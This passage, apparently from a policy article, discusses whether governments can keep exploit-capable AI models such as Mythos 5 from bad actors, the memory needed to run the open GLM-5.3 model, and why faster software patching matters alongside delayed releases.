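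An article in Lawfare made a more fundamental criticism, arguing that governments cannot keep dangerous models from bad actors and should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommended that governments spend less effort on export bans and compulsory safeguards, and more on securing their own systems and those of businesses.

That world had not arrived by autumn 2026. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. Even at one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. GLM-5.3 also scored well below Mythos 5 at writing exploits. But people can rent large computers, and smaller models keep improving, so Lawfare is probably right about the direction.

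Better defences and delayed releases also depend on each other. Twenty weeks help a software maker a lot if it can test and distribute a patch in one week, but very little if it needs a year. Governments can speed up patching by paying for maintenance of widely used free software, or by requiring companies to install urgent patches quickly. Unlike an export order, these measures still help after somebody publishes the weights.
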